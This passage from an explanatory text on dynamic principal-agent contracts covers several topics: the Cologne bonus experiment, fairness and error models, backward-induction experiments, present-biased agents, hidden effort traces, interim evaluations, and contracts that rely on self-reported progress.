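| 30 per success | 12 | 2 of 12 | 1 of 7 | 0 of 5 | 40 | 56.67 |
| 35 per success | 16 | 3 of 16 | 1 of 9 | 3 of 7 | 35 | 37.19 |
| 40 per success | 13 | 6 of 13 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 3 | 60 | 46.15 |
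| 50 for both | 36 | 10 of 36 | 11 of 20 | 1 of 16 | 62.5 | 65.56 |
| 60 for both | 22 | 16 of 22 | 14 of 18 | 0 of 4 | 80 | 71.82 |
| 70 for both | 40 | 38 of 40 | 32 of 38 | 1 of 2 | 70 | 68.25 |
| 80 for both | 25 | 21 of 25 | 20 of 22 | 0 of 3 | 60 | 56.40 |

Most principals (69 percent) chose a both-or-nothing bonus, as the theory predicts. The bonus of 60 earned the most on average, but only 12 percent of principals offered it. The most common offer was 70.

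Principals who offered 60 earned only 3.57 more on average than those who offered 70. The averages imply that 18 of the 22 principals who offered 60 earned 80, two earned 70 and two earned nothing, while 39 of the 40 who offered 70 earned 70. Nieken and Schmitz find a highly significant difference with a test that compares ranks, because most principals who offered 60 did better than every principal who offered 70. But if one more pair at 60 had failed twice instead of succeeding twice, the average there would have dropped to 68.18, just below the average at 70.

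Both of the theory's best contracts leave the agent indifferent, and the menu had no bonus of 41 or 61 to break the tie. At 40 per success, agents worked in 13 of 26 cases, and the principals' average profit was 46.15 instead of 60. The usual assumption that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers failed there. At 60 for two successes, 16 of 22 agents worked in the first period. They may have been cautious, since working gives 20 for certain and coasting gives 40 or nothing. But an agent at 40 per success faces the same gamble in each period, and the groups are too small to tell why behavior differed.

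The groups that failed in the first period are smaller still. At 60, none of the four agents who failed worked afterwards, compared with 14 of the 18 who succeeded. If first-period success made no difference, a gap this large would occur about one time in a hundred. Four cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely, since even if half of all such agents would work, there would be a one-in-sixteen chance that none of the four did. Across all four both-or-nothing bonuses, 2 of 25 agents worked after a failure and 77 of 98 after a success.

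Selection may also contribute to the gap. Only an agent who coasted can fail, so everyone in the failure column had already coasted once, and some of them may be people who tend to coast whatever the incentive. The same selection happens under the contracts that pay per success, but there an early success had no significant effect on later effort. The incentive is therefore the likelier explanation for the gap under the other contracts.

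The agents' first choices fit backward induction, but a simpler method would give the same answers. An agent who compared only "work twice", worth *x* − 40, with "never work", worth *x*/4, would also coast at a bonus of 50 and work at 60. The data are evidence that agents don't overlook their own later effort. An agent who did would expect to coast in the second period, and so would work in the first only at a bonus of 80, but 38 of 40 agents worked at 70.

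### Why principals offered more

Many principals wrote afterwards that a fair offer was 70, half the return from two successes. Nieken and Schmitz examine this with a model by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which people dislike earning either less or more than the other person.

At a bonus of 60, an agent who works in both periods ends up with 20 and the principal with 80. Even the slightest dislike of earning less than the principal then makes the otherwise indifferent agent coast in the first period. At 70, the agent still works unless they would give up more than 0.4 taler to reduce the gap by one taler. So a principal who suspects slight envy does best with 70, even if the principal cares only about money, because a bonus of 60 would bring in 57.5 if the agent coasts at first.

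Nieken and Schmitz also allow for decision errors by assuming that people are more likely to choose options with higher expected gains. The probability of each choice is proportional to e^(λ × expected gain). If λ is zero, people choose at random, and if it is large, they almost always choose the best option. With purely selfish players, the model's fit is about 45 percent of the way from that of random choice to the best possible fit to the data. Adding fairness concerns raises this to about 68 percent.

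In the estimates, only the dislike of being ahead differs clearly from zero, at about a third of a taler per taler of gap. Raising the bonus by one taler costs the principal one taler but narrows the gap by two, so it feels like a net loss of about a third of a taler. The dislike of being ahead therefore doesn't fully explain the principals' generosity, and errors have to explain the rest.

The error model fits the agents' choices less well. With the estimated λ of 0.08 and selfish preferences, the model predicts that about 41, 50, 60 and 69 percent of agents would work in the first period at bonuses of 50, 60, 70 and 80. The actual shares were 28, 73, 95 and 84 percent. The model understates how sharply the agents reacted to the bonus, perhaps because the same λ also has to fit the principals' scattered offers.

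### A threat that backfired

The Cologne experiment did not include termination. Ederer and Manso (2013) studied termination in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, using a task in which the better first action is also riskier. Subjects ran a computerized lemonade stand for 20 periods. A letter from the previous manager described a decent strategy in the business district, but the most profitable strategy was to move to the school and change almost everything else.

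| Pay | Subjects at the best location in the last period |
|---|---|
| Half the profits from all 20 periods | 40% |
| Fixed wage | 60% |
| Half the profits from the last 10 periods | 80% |
| The same, but the game ends after period 10 if early profits are low | 45% |
| The same threat, plus a payment if the game ends early | 65% |

The threat cut the share who found the best location almost in half, and a payment for failing reversed part of the drop. In the student example, a failed presentation suggests idleness, so ending the project there encourages work. At the lemonade stand, poor early profits often suggest that the subject tried something new. The subjects could also reach the profit target without exploring, so the safe way to avoid termination was to stay in the business district. The cable contractor faced the same problem, since the better route led more often to rock.

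### Looking ahead in other games

Experiments with the centipede game test backward induction more directly. Two players take turns either taking the larger share of a growing pile of money or passing, and backward induction predicts that the first player will take immediately. In *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1992) found that first players rarely do. According to EconPort, a teaching site for experimental economics, the first player took immediately in 7 percent of four-move games, 1 percent of six-move games and 15 percent of games with high stakes.

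Passing makes the pile grow, so a little altruism could explain why players pass. Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey removed that motive in *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games* by keeping the total fixed, and players still often did not reach the predicted outcome. Experience may bring play closer to the prediction. In a 2015 replication, *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment*, play moved towards the prediction over ten rounds somewhat faster than in the original experiment.

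Choices alone don't show how a person reached them, so in *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002) recorded what their subjects looked at. Two players bargained over a sum that shrank in each of three rounds, and the amounts stayed hidden on a screen until a player opened them, one at a time. Someone working backwards should look at the last round first, then compare it with the second, and then the second with the first. About 10 percent never opened the last round, as Crawford (2015) reports in *Measuring cognition in economic decisions*. Subjects whose searches were further from the backward order also made offers further from the backward induction prediction.

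In the 1998 working paper by Johnson and colleagues, the predicted opening offer was $1.25 and an equal split was $2.50. Subjects offered an average of $2.11 to another person, $1.84 to a computer they knew would play the equilibrium, and $1.22 to the computer after a lesson in backward induction. Playing a computer removes concern for the other side's feelings, which accounts for $0.27 of the $0.89 drop. The lesson accounts for the other $0.62, so limited calculation looks like the larger cause. Crawford reads the evidence as closer to half and half, perhaps because trained subjects who bargained with untrained ones made offers halfway between $1.25 and $2.11. They knew how to calculate the equilibrium but didn't expect their partners to accept an equilibrium offer.

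Most of this difficulty falls on the principal, who has to predict another person's choice, as players do in bargaining and in the centipede game. The agent knows the contract's terms and has to predict only its own later choice. This may be why the agents in Cologne came closer to the theory than the principals did.

Predicting one's own choices can be hard too. In *Do People Plan?* (2006), Bone, Hey and Suckling gave single players a choice now and another later, and more than half did not appear to plan ahead. Practice didn't help. A later version of the paper stresses that, by design, one plan was better for any player who preferred more money to less. To illustrate the mistake, suppose one door leads to a choice between $10 and nothing, and another leads to $6 for certain. A person who plans values the first door at $10, but a person who averages the two amounts behind it values it at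 $5 and takes the second.

People can fail to follow backward induction even when the prizes are large. *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction* (Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues, 2022) examines more than 40 years of the television show *The Price Is Right*, in which contestants take turns spinning a wheel and decide whether to spin again. Many contestants seem to have considered only how to beat the next player, ignoring the one after that. Contestants' choices improved over the decades.

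### Contracts for agents who are nearly right

A principal can allow for such mistakes in the contract. For a one-stage job, *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* shows how to guard against the worst outcome for the principal when the agent may take any action within δ of its best payoff. The same idea applies to the bonus game. With a both-or-nothing bonus of *x*, the agent gains *x*/2 − 30 more from working in the first period than from coasting. This margin is zero at a bonus of 60, 5 at 70 and 10 at 80.

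| Size of the agent's possible mistake, in taler | Best bonus on the menu | Profit in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 80 |
| up to 5 | 70 | 70 |
| more than 5, up to 10 | 80 | 60 |

The most common offer in Cologne is therefore also the best one for a principal who fears small mistakes. The real agents were kinder than agents in the worst case, so 60 still earned slightly more.

In general, the principal must leave the agent a gain of at least δ to guarantee any profit, because otherwise the agent might choose the null action. *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* concludes that the principal's guaranteed profit is at most the highest welfare minus δ. In the student example, the best pay-halfway contract reaches the corresponding limit for pay-halfway contracts. With δ = 0.1, the teacher's profit falls by 0.1, as it did when the student had another offer worth that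 much. Under a standard contract, guarding against the same δ lowers the profit by about 0.11.

The paper also gives a fast way to compute the best cautious contract in one stage. For each pair of actions, one taken as the agent's best and the other as the most harmful of its near-best actions, the principal solves *n* + 1 linear programs, where *n* is the number of actions. With 3 actions there are 9 pairs, which makes 9 × 4 = 36 programs. If each action profile in a two-stage job counted as one action, the student's 8 profiles would need 64 × 9 = 576. The method would be impractical for the earlier job with 10 intermediate states.

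### Agents who mispredict themselves

Some mistakes are systematic. A person with present bias, for example, gives extra weight to whatever happens now, so a plan that looks good today may look bad when the time comes to carry it out. Chatterjee and Garrett (2026) describe the standard model, which treats such a person as a collection of "selves" at different dates with conflicting preferences. A sophisticated agent foresees what its later self will do, while a naive one expects its later self to share its current preferences.

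Suppose the student counts anything later at three quarters of its value, and the teacher pays 3.1 for a successful program some weeks after the final work. Before the presentation, a naive student expects to work after a fail, since 0.7 × 3.1 = 2.17 is more than the cost of 2. A fail then seems worth 0.48 and a pass 3.1, a difference of 2.62. Early work brings 0.9 × 0.75 × 2.62 = 1.77, slightly less than its cost of 1.8, so the student coasts and plans to work after a fail. After the fail, the cost of 2 is immediate and the gain is worth only 0.75 × 2.17 = 1.63. The student coasts again, and the program succeeds one time in ten.

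A sophisticated student knows that the rescue won't happen. A fail is then worth only 0.31, early work brings 1.88, and the student works.

| Student | Payment for success that gets early work | Teacher's profit | Bonus for a pass that gets early work | Teacher's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No present bias | 2.22 | 2.53 | 2.00 | 2.75 |
| Present bias, sophisticated | 2.96 | 1.85 | 2.67 | 2.15 |
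| Present bias, naive | 3.33 | 1.52 | 2.67 | 2.15 |

If the contract pays a bonus for a pass and nothing for success, the student has no reason to work later, so there is no later effort to mispredict. The teacher can then treat both kinds of student the same way.

*On Repeated Moral Hazard with a Present Biased Agent* (Balletta and Immordino, 2013) adds present bias to Rogerson's two-period model. In one example, an agent with logarithmic utility is equally likely to get a good or a bad first result, and earns a first wage of 150 or 50 accordingly. Under Rogerson's contract, the second wage averages 150 after a good first result and 50 after a bad one. If the agent gives later periods a weight of 0.7 relative to the present, these averages become 135 and 65. The second wage responds less to the first result because the biased agent gives that wage less weight when choosing its first effort.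 With a strong enough bias, the agent would want to borrow against the second wage rather than save part of the first.

The result is simpler for a risk-neutral agent with limited liability. Present bias normally creates a conflict between what an agent wants when signing and what they want when working, but this agent always gains from signing. Balletta and Immordino show that the principal can treat this agent as an ordinary one who is more impatient. In their model, each wage arrives in the same period as the effort it rewards, so the last choice involves no delay, whereas the student makes the naive mistake because the payment for success comes after the final work.

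A sophisticated agent with present bias can still be hard to predict because its earlier choice, unlike an ordinary agent's, can depend on which final action it takes when it is indifferent between two. At a payment of 3.81, for example, the later student is indifferent about working after a fail, but the earlier student values a fail at 1.05 if the later one works and at 0.38 if not. *Time-inconsistent contract theory* (2023) allows for this in a continuous-time model, where one contract can lead to several equilibria that differ in what the agent gets.

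Researchers disagree about whether a principal can profit from an agent's naivety. Yilmaz, in *Contracting with a Naive Time-Inconsistent Agent*, finds that a principal who wants high effort earns the same from a naive agent as from a sophisticated one. Englmaier, Fahn and Schwarz (2017), in *Long-Term Employment Relations When Agents are Present Biased*, reach the opposite conclusion for employment without a fixed end. Their employer offers a menu with one contract that the worker plans to choose in the future and another that the worker actually chooses. For example, a worker might accept poor terms this year because next year's menu includes a path with low pay at first and high pay later. Next year, the worker instead takes the option with more cash now, so the employer never has to pay for the path that attracted the worker. The employer can therefore leave the worker worse off than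 under the outside option, which would be impossible if the worker predicted their own choices correctly. If the job has a known end, the exploitation shrinks as the end approaches.

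## What if the principal and the agent do not see the same information?

The two-step method requires an intermediate state that both parties observe and that determines the costs and probabilities of everything afterwards. Real checkpoints often don't meet these conditions. The agent may know something about its earlier work that the review misses, or the principal may keep the result of the review private. Sometimes only the agent knows how far the project has progressed.

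### When early effort leaves a hidden trace

Suppose a student who works before the presentation learns the program so well that late work after a fail always succeeds. For a student who coasted, late work after a fail still succeeds only 80 percent of the time. Everything else is as before, and the teacher sees only the fail, not whether the student worked before the presentation.

At a payment of 2.5 for success, a student who worked early and failed gets 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 from working again and 0.25 from coasting, and so works. One who coasted early gets 0 from working and 0.25 from coasting, and so gives up. As with the student whom early work tired, a fail now has a separate continuation value for each initial action i:

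U(s,i) = max over j of [ Σₘ P(i,s,j,m) × t(m) − c(i,s,j) ]

Early work is worth 0.9 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 − 1.8 = 0.5 and coasting 0.25, so the student works.

Because of the trace, the principal can no longer check the initial and final actions separately. Separate checks work in the basic model because a final action that is best for an agent who followed the plan is also best for one who didn't. Suppose the teacher wants work before the presentation and again after a fail, and offers 1.98 for a pass and 2.22 for success after a fail. A student who follows the plan expects to gain 0, as does one who coasts only after a fail. Coasting only before the presentation, and then working after the certain fail, gives −0.22. But coasting at both points gives 0.22, so the student does that. Economists call such a change of several actions at once a joint deviation.

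To rule it out, the teacher has to pay 2.22 for a pass too. A single payment of 2.22 for success is enough, and the teacher earns 2.78.

A linear program can still find the cheapest payments for a given plan, but it needs extra variables for the most that a deviating agent could get at each state. With 5 initial actions, 5 final actions and 10 states, the number of conditions on the agent's choices rises from 44 to 244, which is manageable. The problem is much worse in a long relationship, because an agent with five possible actions in each of nine earlier periods has 1,953,125 possible histories of actions.

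Spear and Srivastava's method replaces the contract's long history with one number, the agent's promised utility. This requires the principal to know how the agent ranks the possible continuations of the contract, which she cannot know when the past has lasting effects that only the agent sees. Phelan and Fernandes (1999), in *A Recursive Formulation for Repeated Agency with History Dependence*, add a "threat keeping" constraint. The principal tracks both the utility promised to an agent who followed the plan and the utility an agent who deviated would get from the same terms.

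For the student, the promise and the threat are the two values of a fail. Early work is worthwhile when

0.9 × (payment for a pass) + 0.1 × promise − 1.8 ≥ threat.

| Payment for success after a fail | Promise (worked early) | Threat (coasted early) | Payment for a pass | Teacher's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.75 |
| 2.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 2.22 | 2.78 |
| 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.22 | 2.75 |
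| 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 2.33 | 2.60 |

A student who works fails one time in ten, and a student who coasts always fails. Adding one unit to the threat therefore raises the payment for a pass ten times as much as adding one unit to the promise lowers it.

Jarque (2008), in *Repeated Moral Hazard with Effort Persistence*, notes that Phelan and Fernandes allow two effort levels, two outcomes and an effect of effort that lasts two periods, and that raising any of these numbers makes their method require much more computation.

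Jarque also describes a kind of trace that does no harm. The agent's efforts build up a stock s that raises output, and a fraction ρ of the stock survives into the next period, so that sₜ = ρsₜ₋₁ + eₜ. The cost of effort is proportional to the effort. An agent who shirked last period starts with less, but can make up the shortfall at the same cost per unit as anyone else, so its past doesn't affect the stock it should aim for. If the relationship never ends and β is the discount factor, the agent's total cost is

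Σ βᵗ⁻¹ (sₜ − ρsₜ₋₁) = (1 − βρ) × Σ βᵗ⁻¹ sₜ.

The principal can therefore solve an ordinary problem in which past effort has no lasting effect and each unit of stock gives the agent a disutility of 1 − βρ. With β = 0.85 and ρ = 0.4, as in Jarque's example, that is 0.66. This works as long as the principal never wants the stock to fall faster than it wears off. A student who coasted can't catch up in this way, because no amount of late work gives them the better odds.

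If first-stage effort affects the agent himself, through tiredness or understanding, the principal can remove that effect by giving the second stage to someone else. Schmitz (2005), in *Allocating control in agency problems with limited liability and sequential hidden actions*, finds a reason to change agents even when both parties see the first result and nothing else about the first stage matters. In the model, a first-stage success makes second-stage effort more productive. Motivating effort therefore takes a larger rent after a failure than after a success, which gives an agent who will do both stages a reason to fail in the first.

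For example, suppose early effort costs 0.1 and succeeds half the time, while coasting always fails. Late effort costs 2 and raises the chance of final success from 0.2 to 1 after an early success, and from 0.2 to 0.6 after a failure. The rent for late effort is 0.5 after a success and 1 after a failure. A principal who wants effort throughout pays 3.10 on average with one agent and 2.85 with two. If the principal wants late effort only after a success, one agent is cheaper, at 1.25 compared with 1.35 for two, because the prospect of the later rent motivates the early work. The principal should therefore hire two agents if the finished project is worth more than 8, and one if it is worth less.

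### When the agent doesn't learn the result

In the two-period bonus game from the Cologne experiment, a bonus for two successes must be at least 60 to get the agent to work in both periods. With a smaller bonus, the agent does better by skipping work in the first period and working in the second only if the first succeeds. An agent who doesn't learn the first result can't follow this plan. With a bonus of *x*, its expected payoff is *x* − 40 from working twice, *x*/2 − 20 from working once and *x*/4 from never working. Working twice is best once *x* reaches 53.3, and at that bonus the principal earns 86.7, compared with 80 at a bonus of 60.

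| Bonus | Agent who learns the first result | Agent's gain | Principal's profit | Agent who doesn't | Agent's gain | Principal's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | coasts, then works after a success | 15 | 62.5 | never works | 12.5 | 57.5 |
| 55 | coasts, then works after a success | 17.5 | 60 | works twice | 15 | 85 |
| 60 | works twice | 20 | 80 | works twice | 20 | 80 |

With the bonus fixed at 50, the agent works more if it gets feedback. *The Incentive Effects of Interim Performance Evaluations* (Lizzeri, Meyer and Persico, 1999) finds that this happens in a wide range of cases when the incentive scheme is fixed, and that the agent also earns more. But if the principal can choose the best scheme both with and without feedback, any given level of expected effort costs less without it.

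An agent who sees the interim result can do anything an uninformed agent can, and can also react to the result. If the principal wants the same late action whatever the result, these extra plans only add deviations that the contract must deter. Hiding the result does not help a teacher who offers the student 20/9 for success, because that student coasts after either result.

In Lizzeri and colleagues' model, the two stages produce independent outputs. Chen and Chiu let the quality of an interim version affect what late effort can achieve, and find cases where an evaluation benefits the principal even if she wants effort after every result. The evaluation lets her set a different bonus for each result. In the two jobs below, early effort costs 0.2 and raises the chance of a good version from 0.3 to 0.6, and late effort costs 1.2.

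| | Job A | Job B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success after a good version, without / with late effort | 0.5 / 0.9 | 0.5 / 0.9 |
| Chance of success after a bad version, without / with late effort | 0.1 / 0.4 | 0.3 / 0.5 |
| Bonus without an evaluation | 3.33 | 3.75 |
| Expected payment without an evaluation | 2.33 | 2.78 |
| Bonus with an evaluation, after a good / bad version | 3.00 / 4.00 | 4.07 / 6.00 |
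| Expected payment with an evaluation | 2.26 | 3.40 |

In job A, effort makes success four times as likely after a bad version, but less than twice as likely after a good one. Success after a bad version is therefore strong evidence of effort, and the evaluation lets the principal concentrate pay on that outcome. In job B, effort raises the chance of success by a smaller proportion after a bad version than after a good one. The principal has to offer a bonus of 6 to get the agent to work on a bad version, which makes a bad version so attractive to the agent that the principal also has to raise the bonus for success after a good one.

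Chen and Chiu prove that, for a plan that calls for effort whichever result comes back, the evaluation raises the cost whenever effort has a smaller proportional effect after a bad version than after a good one. If effort has a larger proportional effect after a bad version, the evaluation lowers the cost, provided that the cost of early effort is low enough.

These figures assume that both parties see the evaluation. If only the principal sees it in job A, the principal will be tempted to call a bad version good to save on the bonus. It can make its announcement credible by paying 0.4 whenever it announces a good version, but this raises the expected payment to 2.50, and the evaluation is no longer worthwhile. Chen and Chiu show that evaluation can still be worthwhile in other cases.

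If instead the agent sees the result and can hide a good one, it will claim a bad version to get the higher bonus. The principal then has to offer 4 after either result and pay 2.80 on average. Chen and Chiu find that a principal who wants late effort every time never benefits from an evaluation of this kind. The principal can also give up on late effort after a bad version and pay the agent for reporting one. An agent who falsely claimed a good version would make no late effort and expect 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, so a payment of 0.3 is enough to make it report truthfully.

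Jiang's *Are Interim Performance Evaluations Optimal when the Evaluations are Subject to Manipulation?* describes a related trade-off for agents who can alter the reports on their own performance. Interim evaluations make it easier to motivate agents in the earlier period but lead to more manipulation later.

### When only the agent sees progress

A company that pays a laboratory to find a compound and then test it may have to take the laboratory's word that it has found one. *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress* (Green and Taylor, 2016) studies a project that needs two breakthroughs, where the principal can verify only the second. Breakthroughs arrive at a constant rate λ while the agent works. The agent can instead divert the project's budget, which stops progress and is worth φ per year to the agent. The agent is protected by limited liability, and neither party discounts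 the future.

Suppose a breakthrough takes a year of work on average, the budget is 1 per year, diverting it is worth 0.5 per year to the agent, and the finished project is worth 10.

If the project needed only one breakthrough, the best contract would set a deadline and a reward that shrinks as the deadline approaches. The agent works at a given moment if λ × (R − u) ≥ φ, where R is the reward for a breakthrough now and u is what the agent expects if it continues without one. The principal sets R so that λ × (R − u) = φ. The best deadline is (1/λ) × ln((λΠ − c)/φ), where Π is the value of the project and c is the yearly budget. In the example, it is ln 18, or about 2.9 years.

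When a project needs two breakthroughs, a simple deadline fails near the end because an agent who has made no progress will shirk. With a tenth of a year left, such an agent has less than a 0.5 percent chance of making both breakthroughs in time, but can gain 0.05 for certain by diverting the budget. To make working until the deadline just as attractive, the reward would have to be about 10.7, more than the project is worth.

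A principal who could see progress would simply stop the project at that point. One who can't might ask for a report, but if a "no" ended the project, the agent would say "yes" and divert the budget until the deadline. The principal could buy honesty by paying an agent who admits to no progress what it would have gained by lying. This is cheaper than funding the shirking, and Green and Taylor then improve on it. In their best contract, the agent gets the same value as a chance to continue:

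| When | What happens | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the soft deadline | The principal funds the project and needs no reports | 2.95 years |
| The agent reports progress at or after the soft deadline | The agent gets a fixed time to finish | 1.32 years |
| The agent reports no progress | The principal ends the project at a constant random rate until the agent reports progress | 0.76 per year |

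An agent without progress gains nothing by lying. If it falsely reports progress, it can divert funds for 1.32 years, which is worth 0.66. Under a termination rate of 0.76 per year, an agent that never makes progress also lasts 1.32 years on average, so probation is worth 0.66 too. The agent is also willing to work on probation, because work produces breakthroughs at a rate of one per year and each raises its expected gain by 0.5, which matches the 0.5 per year from diverting. An agent that has made progress strictly prefers to report it, since waiting only risks termination.

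Paying an agent to leave would cost the principal 0.66. Probation leaves the agent no worse off than the payment would, and it is worth 2.52 to the principal, because 57 percent of the agents on probation make the first breakthrough before the project ends. Overall, the agents finish 93 percent of projects, the principal earns 5.24 and the agent gains 2.13. If the principal could do the work itself, it would earn 8.

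The probation works only if the principal keeps its word. Green and Taylor suggest that the principal could secretly draw the termination date in advance. But when that date arrives, the project is still worth 2.52 to the principal, so this threat has the same weakness as the teacher's threat to end the program after a fail. Green and Taylor assume full commitment and leave the case without it to later research. They also note that funding agencies don't announce random deadlines, although their rules are often vague about what happens to late reports.

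Green and Taylor find that the principal gains by making reports slightly costly to file. Every agent who lies at the soft deadline bears the cost, but an honest agent who has already finished never files a report. In the example, 79 percent of projects finish before the soft deadline. A large cost would hurt the principal, who has to compensate honest agents for it.

The principal, who cannot see progress, does worse if it hides progress from the agent too. An agent who doesn't know whether it has made the first breakthrough is easier to keep working, as in the bonus game, and the best contract becomes a plain deadline. But random termination would then also end projects that are halfway to success. In Green and Taylor's model, learning from the agent which projects to spare is worth more to the principal than the rent it must give the agent to report honestly.

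### Lies and hidden actions together

In Green and Taylor's model, the principal has to guard against an agent who falsely reports progress and then diverts the budget. This combination is worth 0.66 to the agent, while falsely reporting progress and continuing to work has an expected gain of only 0.51. A probation worth 0.51 is therefore not enough to keep the agent honest.

*A Theory of Dynamic Mechanism Design with Endogenous Information and Hidden Actions* (Tian, 2026) works out the general conditions for any number of periods and agents. An agent's private history includes its past actions as well as what it has privately observed. Under certain conditions on beliefs, the principal can replace any contract, without changing what it achieves, with one that asks agents to report their whole private histories, recommends actions to them, and makes it best for them to report honestly and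 follow the recommendations.

Tian splits this requirement into two tests for each period. First, the recommended action must be best for the agent whenever it has to act. Second, a true report must be worth at least as much to the agent as any false one, even if the agent can choose its later actions freely after lying. The second test detects the lie worth 0.66.

In many earlier models, the agent reports only its current situation. Tian argues that this may not be enough when hidden actions affect what happens later. In the example with the hidden trace, the teacher already knows that the student failed but not whether the student had worked.

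Tian also finds that choosing pay and disclosure separately can miss the best combination. In the bonus game, a principal who had already set the bonus at 50 would tell the agent the first result, because that raises its profit from 57.5 to 62.5. A principal who chose the bonus and disclosure together would keep the result secret, pay 53.3 and earn 86.7.
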